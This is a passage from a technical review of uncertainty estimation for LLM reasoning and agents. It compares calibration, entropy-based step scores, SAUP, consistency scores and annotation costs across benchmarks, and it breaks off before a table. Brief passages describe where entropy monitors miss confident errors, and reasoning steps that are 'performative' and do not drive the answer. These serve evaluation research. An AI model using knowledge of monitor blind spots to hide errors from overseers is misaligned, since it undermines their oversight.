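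*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Solving it often improved both calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. For Sonnet on logic problems, though, both got worse, with calibration error rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. Training may help. With the method in *CALIBER* (2026), confidence rose more on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong.

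Calibration can also seem to decay within a single chain. Xinghao Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, turned the token probabilities of each step into a confidence and compared it with whether the final answer was right. For Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But the confidences at the first step all lay between 0.802 and 0.818, so the error there is little more than the gap between a nearly constant confidence and the 63% accuracy. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and harder problems tend to need them, so the rise may just reflect lower accuracy on the problems that remain.

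### Hesitant steps and wrong steps

A step score can find errors only if models tend to be less certain where they go wrong, and there is good evidence that they are, on average. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the invalid steps in its solutions to competition mathematics problems. Entropy spiked where the reasoning first became invalid, and invalid steps had higher entropy than valid ones. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the text. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) likewise found higher entropy in wrong predictions at key positions, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters.

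However, averages can differ even when the underlying values overlap heavily, so neither of these results shows how many wrong steps look confident. Theron's experiment measured this directly for stated confidence, using Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in 2,017 flawed solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. At that step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at most 1.6% of any other model's.

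Theron found AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561 when comparing only steps at the same position in a solution. When all positions were pooled, the step number alone reached 0.692 to 0.739, because once a solution has gone wrong, every later step counts as off track. The models' confidence in all the steps so far also barely reflected doubt about earlier steps. It was nearly the same as their confidence in the latest step, and for Qwen it was 9.2 points higher than the product of the step confidences.

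These findings are consistent with the entropy spikes. A model can spread its probability over several continuations, pick one, and then write "98%" after it. Token probabilities therefore seem to be a better indicator of uncertainty than the confidence figures a model writes, at least for small models without special training.

### Fluent errors

Even token probabilities miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied correct and incorrect solutions from two Qwen3 base models, using 20 mathematics problems per model. They restarted the model 64 times from just before a passage where it had been confident, and 64 times from just before one where it had been uncertain. The table shows how often these new attempts were correct.

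| Model | Original solution | Restart at a confident passage | Restart at a hesitant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | right | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Hesitation seems to mark the places where the outcome is still open. In a right solution, the model could still go wrong there, but in a wrong solution, those places gave it the best chance of reaching the right answer. The confident passages in wrong solutions led to failure almost every time, yet a score based on entropy would pass them and flag the hesitant ones. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, the two effects nearly cancel. The 4B model succeeds in 32% of restarts from confident passages and 28% from hesitant ones, and the 8B model in 33% and 29%.

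*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a monitor centred on the model's own entropy can't react to a token the model is sure of, whether or not that token is right. In the paper's test on artificial token streams, such a monitor caught 42% of the cases in which a model confidently repeated itself and raised false alarms on 63% of the healthy streams.

Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions are especially hard to detect. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) tried to detect them using average log-probability and three similar scores on StrategyQA, the dataset where SAUP made its largest gains. All four scores had an F1 of zero for all three models tested, because the tuned thresholds accepted every answer. The scores might still rank answers slightly better than chance, but they could not be used to flag wrong ones.

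### Harmless hesitation and later corrections

The opposite mistake is to flag steps that are fine. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain and found many words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check". Some of these words introduce a second look at the problem, which is often useful. If a model correctly writes "Wait, that should be 14", RCC may lower its confidence at the step where the solution improves.

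Scores based on wording have a similar weakness. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.1 answering a question about sneezing correctly but using phrases such as "I think", which greatly lowered its confidence score. Its repeated answers all agreed, so a consistency score would have been high.

Zhao's experiment measured how often both kinds of mistake occur. After each step, the model completed the solution five times, and the entropy of the five answers showed how much they disagreed. In 221 of the 300 chains, entropy never rose from one step to the next, yet 69 of these chains (31%) were wrong. The other 79 chains wavered, meaning that entropy rose at least once, and 37 of them (47%) were right. (The paper also gives 42 as the number of wavering chains that were right, but its accuracy figures show that 42 were wrong.) In a larger run on all 1,319 GSM8K problems,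 81.7% of the wavering chains were right, compared with 93.2% of the others. Wavering chains were more likely to be wrong in that run, but flagging them all as errors would have been a mistake in more than four out of five cases.

A solution can contain an error and still end in the right answer. In Theron's data, this happened in 231 of the 2,017 solutions with an error, or 11%. For Llama, the share was 17%. Flagging the error in such a solution would count as a false alarm, as with the San Marco run.

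Hesitation and accuracy can also change separately. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to be less uncertain, which lowered its propagation score on MATH-500 by 20% and raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 57.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 61.0% and left the propagation score unchanged.

### Steps that don't affect the answer

All these methods assume that the written steps are how the model reaches its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 responses containing 1,704 steps that it classifies as confabulated, meaning they look like reasoning but change nothing. It tracked the probability of the model's answer through each response. The answer never changed during the confabulated steps, and in 90% of them its probability hardly moved. Confabulated steps made up 31% of all steps in these responses. The study selected the responses because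 they contained such steps, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

Such text can distort a step score in either direction. If a wrong answer is already fixed and the model then writes three fluent steps of apparent checking, RCC with $\delta$ = 0.4 gives those steps 78% of the weight. If the checks contain hesitant wording, the score falls even though the answer was already fixed.

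One alternative to relying on the written text is to read the model's internal activations. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple classifiers on single attention heads, which are small components of the network, to tell right steps from wrong ones. The best classifier was 85% accurate. But for the school mathematics problems, the right steps came from the dataset and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier could partly have learned to recognise who wrote a step.

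A classifier can also use a step's position as a shortcut for detecting errors. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained a similar classifier on medical reasoning and reached an AUROC of about 0.82. In those chains, the share of wrong steps rose from 8.9% in the first fifth to 46.0% in the last, and the same activations predicted whether a step came early or late with an AUROC of 0.96. Some of the classifier's apparent ability to detect errors therefore came from detecting how far along the chain a step was.

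## What annotation costs and what it buys

Training a classifier to recognise wrong steps requires examples that someone has marked as wrong. SAUP's hidden Markov model also needs labels from human annotators, who classify each step as correct, moderately deviated or highly deviated. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tables, the version of SAUP that uses these labels has an average AUROC only 0.009 higher than a version that uses none.

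### Labelling steps or labelling outcomes

The number of labels depends on what a method needs to know.

| Label | Labels for a 50-step run | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation state of every step | 50, each with three possible values | training SAUP's hidden Markov model |
| Correctness of every step | 50, or fewer if labelling stops at the first error | checking step calibration, estimating the hazard, finding where a run went wrong |
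| Final outcome | 1 | correcting calibration, setting thresholds, tuning parameters such as TRACER's |

UProp and SAUP's distance-only variant, SAUP-D, compute their scores without labels. Testing them still requires final outcomes, because calculating an AUROC requires knowing which runs failed. Outcomes are easy to get when there is an answer key or a test suite, but free-form answers take more work.

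Step labels take far more time. At one minute per step, labelling 500 runs takes 33 hours if each run has four steps and 417 hours if each has 50. The one-minute figure is invented and probably too low for long runs, where the annotator has to remember what the agent found forty steps earlier. Neither version of the SAUP paper reports how many steps were labelled, how long the labelling took or how often two annotators agreed.

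Annotators can save some work by marking only a few points in each run, as they did for *Failure as a Process*. They still had to read the runs but didn't have to grade every harmless step.

### Why annotators can disagree about a step

In SAUP's coffee example, the third step checks whether suppressing appetite works for long-term weight loss. Zhao and colleagues call the drift there moderate. But the question is relevant, and the result, that many appetite suppressants lose their effect, should have made the agent more doubtful. An annotator could reasonably call this step correct and place the first deviation later, where the agent turns to commercial weight-loss programmes or where it ignores what it read.

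The example about the state senator has the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues rate the deviation as moderate when the agent searches for the "birthplace of a Senator" and as high when it looks up Barack Obama. But the first search already omits the district, so its deviation could also be rated high. If the states have weights of 1, 2 and 3, rating it high instead of moderate raises the step's weight by 50%, from 2 to 3.

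Knowing how the run ended makes labelling easier, but it also changes the labels. Opening the wrong file looks like a harmless detour if the agent notices and closes it, but like the start of the failure if the agent edits that file ten steps later. Lin and colleagues point out that even whether a step achieved its local goal may depend on later events. An annotator who reads only as far as the current step will miss some of these cases, while one who reads the whole run uses information that a live monitor won't have.

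Software can sometimes provide the labels. Tests can check the programs that code agents write, and in ALFWorld a planner computes whether each action brought the goal closer. However, Lin and colleagues discarded 19% of their Llama agent's runs because planner calls were slow, and most real tasks have no such planner.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that manual annotation is slow and costly, that it may not generalise to very complex scenarios, and that the labels "are still prone to errors".

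### What the labels add to SAUP's AUROC

SAUP's comparison of weighting schemes gives the best available estimate of the benefit of annotation. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models for each question set, and over all nine combinations of model and question set.

| Weights | Labels needed | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (root mean square) | no | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.668 |
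| Position (SAUP-P) | no | 0.753 | 0.628 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| Distance and position (SAUP-PD) | no | 0.762 | 0.632 | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Distance (SAUP-D) | no | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| Hidden Markov model | yes | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.735 |

Distance weights raise the average AUROC by 0.058 over no weights, and learned weights add another 0.009. This second gain makes little practical difference. If we again assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an operator willing to check 20% of the right answers would catch about 41% of the wrong answers without weights, 50% with distance weights and 52% with learned weights.

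The labels add least on StrategyQA, where SAUP's total gain was largest. Distance weights, which need no labels, account for 0.145 of the improvement there, and the learned version adds another 0.003. With Llama 3 70B, distance weights score higher than the learned version, 0.809 to 0.783. On HotpotQA and MMLU, the learned version provides almost half of a much smaller total improvement. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, the learned version is never more than 0.005 ahead of distance weights.

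Zhao and colleagues write that the learned version beats the others "by a clear margin". It beats SAUP-D in eight of the nine combinations, so a small benefit is plausible. But the differences range from −0.026 to 0.032, and their average has a 95% interval of about −0.004 to 0.022 if they are treated as nine independent results. This interval is only a rough guide because the results share questions and models.

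It is also unclear whether the labels produce any of the benefit. SAUP-D weights each step by its own distances, whereas the hidden Markov model also takes earlier steps into account. That could help even without labels, since one can fit the model to the distances alone, as Bouchard and Chauhan did. Nobody has compared the same hidden Markov model with and without annotated states, so 0.009 estimates the combined contribution of the labels and the model.

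Duan and colleagues object that SAUP needs labels from the test domain, which is a fair criticism of the learned version. The model learns which distances are typical of a correct step, and these could be quite different for a Wikipedia search and a Linux command. The objection doesn't apply to SAUP-D, which produced most of the gain, or to the hand-set weights that Almeida and colleagues used.

UProp uses samples instead of labels, but it has to draw them for every task. SAUP's labels only need to be collected once if they carry over to new tasks. Tests outside the original domain could show whether they do. If they don't, SAUP needs new annotators for each domain.

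### Hidden Markov model, LSTM or Transformer

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a more powerful model would make better use of the labels. On StrategyQA, they replaced the hidden Markov model with either an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, or a small Transformer, the architecture behind language models. The hidden Markov model performed well with small training sets, while the other two improved as the sets grew. Zhao and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are an option when there is enough data and that the Transformer needs impractically large datasets.

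This result is unsurprising given how many parameters each model has. A hidden Markov model with three states, two distances and one bell curve per state has 23 free parameters. SAUP uses mixtures of bell curves, which need somewhat more. A very small LSTM with 16 memory units has about 1,270. A hundred annotated runs of four steps provide 400 labels, which is 17 per parameter for the hidden Markov model but only one for every three parameters of the LSTM.

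StrategyQA is a poor test of whether a longer memory helps, however, because the runs in SAUP's plot have only two to seven steps. On a 50-step task, an early mistake could matter long after the agent seemed to have recovered. A hidden Markov model has to carry that information in its current state, whereas an LSTM could learn to store it separately. The larger models might therefore be worth the labels they need on long tasks, but long runs also take the most work to label.

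Any trained model also has to beat SAUP-D, which needs no training set and reaches an AUROC of 0.755, 0.809 or 0.806 on StrategyQA, depending on the agent. The hidden Markov model beats SAUP-D by 0.032 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.003 for GPT-4o, but does not beat it for Llama 3 70B. A larger training set is worth annotating only if it improves the trained model's results relative to SAUP-D.

### The shortage of clean runs at late steps

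Even a large set of labelled runs provides little data on the hazard at late steps, because only runs with no earlier failure count. If 1,000 runs have a hazard of 5% at every step, about 215 of them ($1{,}000 \times 0.95^{30}$) will have had no failure after 30 steps.

| Steps completed | Runs without a failure | Expected failures at the next step | Standard error of the next step's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
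| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 215 | 11 | 1.5 points |
| 60 | 46 | 2 | 3.2 points |

With 215 runs, the 95% interval for the hazard at step 31 is about 2% to 8%. The chance of getting through 30 steps would be 55% if the hazard were 2% at every step, and 8% if it were 8%. Estimating the hazard at step 31 as precisely as at step 1 would take about 4,700 runs instead of 1,000.

This still gives only an average over all the clean runs, whereas a monitor needs the risk given observable signals such as the agent's confidence. Splitting the 215 runs into five confidence groups leaves 43 in each, with about two failures per group at the next step. Lin and colleagues note that estimating the hazard from the history requires further modelling assumptions.

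The simplest such assumption is that neighbouring steps have the same hazard. Pooling steps 31 to 40 provides about 1,720 observations from the same 1,000 runs and reduces the standard error to 0.5 points. SAUP's hidden Markov model goes further by using the same transition probabilities at every step, so a label from step 3 also helps estimate the state at step 30. This saves a lot of annotation, but if steps get harder in longer tasks, as they did in the arithmetic chains with Qwen3-8B, a model trained mostly on early steps will underestimate the risk of later ones.

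### Labels written by a language model

Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could use language models to produce labels. Others already do this. Theron, for example, used them to find the first errors in mathematics solutions. This removes most of the human work, but it is doubtful that the labels would be accurate on agent trajectories. FALAT's language model found the decisive step in fewer than half of the failed runs, although that task is harder than judging whether a given step is sound.

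Fairly accurate labels can still give a badly wrong trajectory score, because failures are rare at each step. Suppose the true hazard is 5% and the labelling model mislabels 10% of good steps and 10% of bad ones. It correctly marks 4.5% of all steps as failures and wrongly marks another 9.5%. The measured hazard is 14%, and two thirds of the marked steps are false alarms. Over 30 steps, the estimated chance of success falls from 21% to 1%. With a labelling error of 1%, the measured hazard is 5.9% and the estimate is 16%, which is much better but still too low.

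If one knows the labelling error $e$, one can correct the measured hazard $m$:

$$\lambda = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With $m$ = 0.14 and $e$ = 0.10, the correction returns the true hazard of 0.05. But estimating $e$ requires human labels. If annotators check 200 steps and disagree with the model on 20, the 95% interval for $e$ is about 6% to 14%, and the corrected hazard could be anywhere from 9% down to zero. Checking 2,000 steps narrows the hazard's range to 3.5–6.4%, but using those 2,000 human labels alone would give 4–6%. This way of combining the labels is therefore worse than leaving the model out when estimating an average hazard. Machine labels are more promising for training a classifier or a hidden Markov model, where some noise is tolerable and quantity matters more.

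The arithmetic also holds only if labelling errors are unrelated to the agent's uncertainty. A labelling model may mark confident, fluent steps as correct for the same reasons the agent produced them. An uncertainty score based on token probabilities would then agree with the labels more often than with the truth, and its AUROC would look too high, as Santilli and colleagues showed for graded answers.

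### Labels from repeated completions

Success rates from restarting the agent at intermediate points can also replace human labels. Lin and colleagues describe how *Math-Shepherd*, a 2024 method for training models on mathematics, uses this technique. They observe that a model trained to predict these success rates is a learned estimator of whether the trajectory will succeed. The labels therefore come close to what an uncertainty score is meant to provide.

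The difficulty is getting enough restarts. Suppose a bad step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. It takes about 200 restarts from before the step and 200 from after it for that drop to be twice its standard error. Ten restarts per point are enough only to find steps that nearly eliminate the chance of success.

When the chance of success drops at only one step, a binary search can find that step with less computation. The search restarts the agent several times from the middle of the run, checks whether it still usually succeeds, and continues in the half that must contain the drop. Six restart points are enough for a 50-step run. With ten restarts at each point, the agent would take roughly 1,500 steps in total, compared with about 12,000 if it were restarted ten times from every step. The search can miss the error if the chance of success falls, recovers and falls again.

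These labels also depend on the agent, because they measure how often it recovers from a given point. A stronger agent might recover far more often, so after every change of model one would have to repeat the restarts or accept labels that describe the old agent. A human judgement that a search looked for the wrong person would still be valid after such a change.

### Using only final outcomes

For some purposes, labelling only the final outcomes is enough. Lin and colleagues tested how many labelled runs are needed, using their 300 HotpotQA runs with Qwen2.5-32B. They used the labelled runs either to correct the agent's stated chance of success or to fit a simple model based on the number of steps taken. Both methods had a lower calibration error than the uncorrected confidence in about three quarters of the random splits with 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them with 200.

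The labels did not improve the ranking. The step-count model's AUROC stayed near 0.56 regardless of the number of runs used. On all 300 runs, correcting the stated confidence reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.588 compared with 0.591. A few dozen outcomes can show how much to discount an agent's confidence, but better ranking requires new information about the run, such as SAUP's distances.

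Pooling the steps makes the improved calibration look better than it is. Lin and colleagues applied one correction to the confidences from all steps, and at the worst step number the corrected confidence still had an error of 0.260. Correcting each step number separately would require enough runs that reach it, and only 15 of the 300 reached the sixth step.

Researchers can also use final outcomes to tune a method that already has informative signals, as was done for TRACER. For SAUP, they could use outcomes to choose the weights of the hidden states or to choose among the three label-free variants. Picking the best variant for each combination of model and dataset gives an average AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.735 for the version trained on step labels. That choice uses the test results, which favors the label-free variants, so a fair test would choose on separate questions. Zhao and colleagues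 had already graded every answer to calculate AUROC, so they could have run this test without further annotation.

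## Independent tests on other tasks and models

Most of the AUROCs so far come from teams testing their own propagation methods. Bouchard and Chauhan, who published a comparison in August 2026, had no such method of their own. They tested simpler scores on tool-using tasks and included SAUP-like weights as an extra baseline. But they designed several of the consistency scores they tested, so the good results for those scores warrant a bit more caution.

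They ran five models: GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4 (a benchmark for calling software functions) and the airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent did every task once at temperature 0, then three more times with random sampling. They tested how well the scores predicted whether the first run succeeded. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

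This gives 20 combinations of model and task set. In eight of them, the rarer outcome occurred fewer than 20 times, and the 95% intervals typically extend 0.17 on either side of the AUROC. Patterns across many combinations are therefore more informative than any single AUROC.

### Six definitions of agreement

A consistency score needs a rule for measuring how much two runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan tried six rules and averaged each rule's scores over the three extra runs. Four of the rules compare only the type of each action, meaning which tool the agent called or whether it wrote to the user.

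- **Final message:** a small language model estimates the probability that the two closing messages do not contradict each other.
- **First action:** the score is 1 if both runs begin with the same type of action and 0 otherwise.
- **Action set:** the number of action types that both runs used, divided by the number that either used.
- **Action distribution:** one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the runs' shares of each action type.
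- **Action edits:** the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of action types into the other, divided by the length of the longer one and subtracted from 1.
- **Judged equivalence:** another model, Gemini Flash-Lite, reads both runs and decides whether they reached the same outcome.

Suppose one run looks up an order twice, refunds it and writes to the customer once, while another looks it up once, refunds it and writes twice. The first-action and action-set scores are both 1, the distribution score is 0.94 and the edit score is 0.5. If the second run refunded the wrong order, judged equivalence should drop from 1 to 0, but the other four scores would stay the same because they don't measure what the agent entered into the tool.

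The judge was fairly accurate on 1,365 pairs of runs where the final state of the database showed whether the outcomes matched. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it correctly labelled 93% of all the equivalent pairs.

### The same probabilities, opposite rankings

The AUROC of the token-probability scores depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, sequence likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all turns, but 0.228 when taken from the first turn alone. Using the lowest value over the run gave 0.50, and using the last turn gave 0.42. On the retail tasks, the same model and score gave 0.56 for both the average and the first turn.

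Even the AUROC of 0.725 probably has little to do with certainty. Sequence likelihood falls as an action gets longer, and the successful runs probably contained shorter actions. With a length-corrected version, the average over turns had an AUROC of only 0.34.

The main comparison tests three token-probability scores with four ways of combining turns on each of the 20 combinations, giving 240 results. Of these, 91 are below 0.5. Most of the 91 could be noise, but 21 have a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, and we would expect only about six if all the scores were useless. Fifteen of the 21 are on the telecom tasks and five are on the airline tasks.

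Reversing the score doesn't fix this, because the direction changes with the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected likelihood averaged over turns has an AUROC of 0.68 on BFCL-v4 and 0.17 on the airline tasks. Reversing it would raise the AUROC on the airline tasks to 0.83 but lower it on BFCL-v4 to 0.32.

One possible cause is that stuck agents write predictable text. Qwen2.5-7B took 20.9 turns on average in failed airline runs and 12.9 in successful ones. If many of the extra turns repeat earlier requests, the model will give each word a high probability, and its average uncertainty will fall as the run gets worse. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test this explanation.

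### What each family costs

The table shows what each family of scores needs beyond the original run and how well it ranked the outcomes. The average uses the best score in the family for each of the 20 combinations.

| Family | Extra agent runs | Other model calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | none | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
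| Agreement of actions | 3 | none | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of final messages | 3 | 6, to a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judged equivalence | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking the best score after seeing the results favours families with more members. At these sample sizes, the best of twelve unrelated random scores would average about 0.61, and the 0.628 for token probabilities is only slightly higher. The corresponding averages are about 0.57 for the four action scores and 0.54 for the two self-assessment scores. Scores within a family are related, so the real advantage is smaller. Judged equivalence is a single score and has no such advantage, which makes its 0.686 one of the stronger results in the table. P(True) alone averages 0.64.

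Judging adds only about $0.002 per task, and most of the extra cost comes from running the agent three more times. More runs might improve the ranking, since the score for judged equivalence on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three.

Self-assessment takes much less compute but is less dependable. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Success rates don't explain the spread on the airline tasks, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of them but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

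### Counting turns

An appendix to the comparison includes a baseline that predicts failure without any uncertainty estimate, using the number of turns in the finished run and treating longer runs as more likely to fail. Its AUROC averages 0.66 over the 15 combinations on τ²-bench, compared with 0.59 for P(True) and 0.62 for the best token-probability score, chosen for each combination in hindsight. Only the consistency scores are competitive with this baseline, with judged equivalence at 0.68.

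The turn count was close to chance for MiniMax-M3 on the retail and telecom tasks (0.51 and 0.52) and below chance for GPT-4o mini on telecom (0.40). Bouchard and Chauhan compared the turn count with the uncertainty scores but didn't combine them, so it is still unknown whether the scores add anything to the turn count.

### Agents that fail the same way every time

Consistency scores rely on the assumption that an agent repeats itself when it is right and varies when it is wrong. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of runs where both succeeded and 22% of pairs where only one did. When both runs failed, it still found the same outcome in 40% of pairs.

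This matters most for weak agents. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and the AUROC of judged equivalence was 0.342. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs, and agreement among its actions ranked the outcomes worse than chance.

The scores also reflect variation in the simulated customer, because every extra run includes a new conversation with it. To isolate the agent, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the transcripts of GPT-4o mini's airline runs fixed and resampled only its next action at each of 647 points. The best AUROC was 0.588, compared with 0.647 for judged equivalence using full runs. With 50 tasks, that difference could easily be noise.

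### SAUP-like weights on customer-service tasks

The SAUP-inspired controls did poorly on τ²-bench. Their average AUROCs over the 15 combinations were 0.434 with distance and position weights, 0.433 with position weights, 0.427 with a hidden Markov model and 0.426 with distance weights. The best simple rule, the sequence likelihood of the last turn, averaged 0.53. The hidden Markov version averaged 0.55 on the retail tasks, 0.39 on airline and 0.34 on telecom.

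The most useful control used equal weights and also averaged 0.426. The hidden Markov model beat it in 7 of the 15 combinations, about what one would expect if the weights had no effect. SAUP's weights can only scale the uncertainty of the action tokens, and that uncertainty already ranked the runs slightly worse than chance before any weighting.

Bouchard and Chauhan warn that this is "not a faithful reproduction" and is not evidence for or against the original method, because their traces lack the separate thoughts and step labels that SAUP uses.

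The warning is fair, but the result still matters to anyone whose agent produces similar traces, because they would have to build much the same approximation.

### A rebuilt SAUP that did better

*From Sequence to Structure*, the paper that introduced RUPA, used a rebuilt SAUP as a baseline and got much higher AUROCs for it than the other study did. With Qwen3.5-27B, SAUP's AUROC was 0.630 on τ²-bench, 0.491 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.665 on GAIA. Its average over six models on τ²-bench was 0.664, compared with 0.427 for the version with the hidden Markov model in the other study.

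SAUP's weights explain little of this gap. Plain predictive entropy averaged 0.646 on τ²-bench in the RUPA tests, while the equal-weights control averaged 0.426 in the other study, which accounts for 0.22 of the 0.24 difference. The two teams disagree mainly about whether the agents' token probabilities carry any useful information on these tasks.

The RUPA tests provide mild evidence that SAUP improves on predictive entropy. Across all three benchmarks, SAUP beat predictive entropy in 15 of 18 combinations, by 0.031 on average. In its developers' own tests, SAUP beat the best single-step score by a much larger margin, 0.087.

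The two set-ups differ in several ways that could affect the token probabilities.

| | Bouchard and Chauhan | *From Sequence to Structure* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, three of them with 7 to 20 billion parameters | six, with 26 to 230 billion parameters |
| Text available for scoring | actions only | full reasoning and actions |
| Outputs used for the step uncertainty | one | three samples for methods that need them |
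| τ²-bench results | separate for each domain | one figure |

The reasoning text is a plausible cause. An agent may be uncertain about which policy applies and then write the resulting tool call confidently. A score that covers only the call would miss the earlier uncertainty.

Reporting one figure for all of τ²-bench could matter just as much. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in one domain and 20 of 100 in another, and every run in the harder domain has a higher uncertainty score than any run in the easier one. If the score's AUROC is 0.3 within each domain, it is 0.74 on all 200 tasks together, mostly because of the difference between the domains.

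*From Sequence to Structure* itself provides some evidence for this. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on the airline tasks and 0.301 on the retail tasks. In the main results, the same model and score have an AUROC of 0.547 on τ²-bench. The paper describes the preliminary values as close to random guessing, but an AUROC of 0.205 means the score put about four in five pairs in the wrong order. Pooling the domains or combining the steps differently could explain the rise to 0.547. Within a domain, the two studies' results may differ less than their averages do.

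Testing both versions of SAUP on the same trajectories would settle most of this. Thoughts and actions should be recorded separately, so that each version can be tested on the thoughts alone, the actions alone and both together. The results should be reported separately for each domain and include equal weights and a turn count for comparison. If the rebuilt SAUP fell below 0.5 when it was given only the actions, the missing thoughts would be the main cause. If both versions did well on the larger models' runs and badly on the smaller models' runs, the main cause would be the difference in models.

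### SAUP on its original question sets

Shi and colleagues tested SAUP with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B as a baseline for their own method. They used question sets that SAUP's developers had also used, and it did much worse on these too.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.648 | 0.430 |
| StrategyQA | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| MMLU, mathematics only | 0.648 | 0.370 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.590 | 0.579 |

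The SAUP paper had reported 0.783 to 0.809 on StrategyQA, the dataset where SAUP did best. The two new StrategyQA values agree to four decimals even though different models gave the answers, so one of them might be a copying error. But other propagation methods also scored near chance on StrategyQA, with TRACER at 0.540 and 0.534 and UProp at 0.462 and 0.519.

This was a harder setting for SAUP than its original one. Shi and colleagues split each question into two stages. In the first, the agent forms an opinion from private evidence, and in the second it receives that opinion and then new public evidence. The agent doesn't choose its own searches, so it has little chance to wander off. SAUP's StrategyQA results came mostly from measuring how far the agent had wandered, so SAUP loses that advantage here. The results are therefore weak evidence against using SAUP on search agents, but they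 suggest that its AUROCs won't carry over to other kinds of pipeline.

### Web research favours self-assessment

Li and colleagues found a different order among the families. They tested five open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The agent's stated confidence at its last step had an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.921 across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. None of the methods they tested for combining it with confidences from earlier steps did better on average.

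The AUROC of the average token probability at the last step again varied widely. It was 0.853 for Qwen3.5-122B on BrowseComp but 0.481 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on HLE.

The ten consistency scores, which used eight runs per task and covered two of the models, mostly did worse than stated confidence. Stated confidence beat all ten on both versions of BrowseComp. On HLE, a version of semantic entropy that counts answers beat stated confidence, scoring 0.783 compared with 0.763 for one model and 0.822 compared with 0.744 for the other.

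The task probably explains part of the difference from τ²-bench. A BrowseComp question lists several clues, so an agent can check a candidate answer against each one. In customer service, an agent that has misread the airline's policy will probably misread it again when it judges its own work. The web-research models were also mostly much larger, so the two comparisons don't isolate the effect of the task.

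### Calibrators that move to a new task

If the best score depends on the task, one could train a model to combine many signals and hope that the combination carries over. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tried this with a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC. It summarises the token probabilities of a run in 48 features, which fall into four groups:

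- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its values at the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps

A logistic regression then turns the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a confidence:

$$C = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and needs only the final outcomes of past runs. One version of HTC also drops the features that help least. On its original tasks, this version had an AUROC of 0.752 on SimpleQA and 0.706 on GPQA, compared with 0.699 and 0.649 for the best untrained baseline.

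Zhang and colleagues then trained HTC on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares this version with one trained on the target questions.

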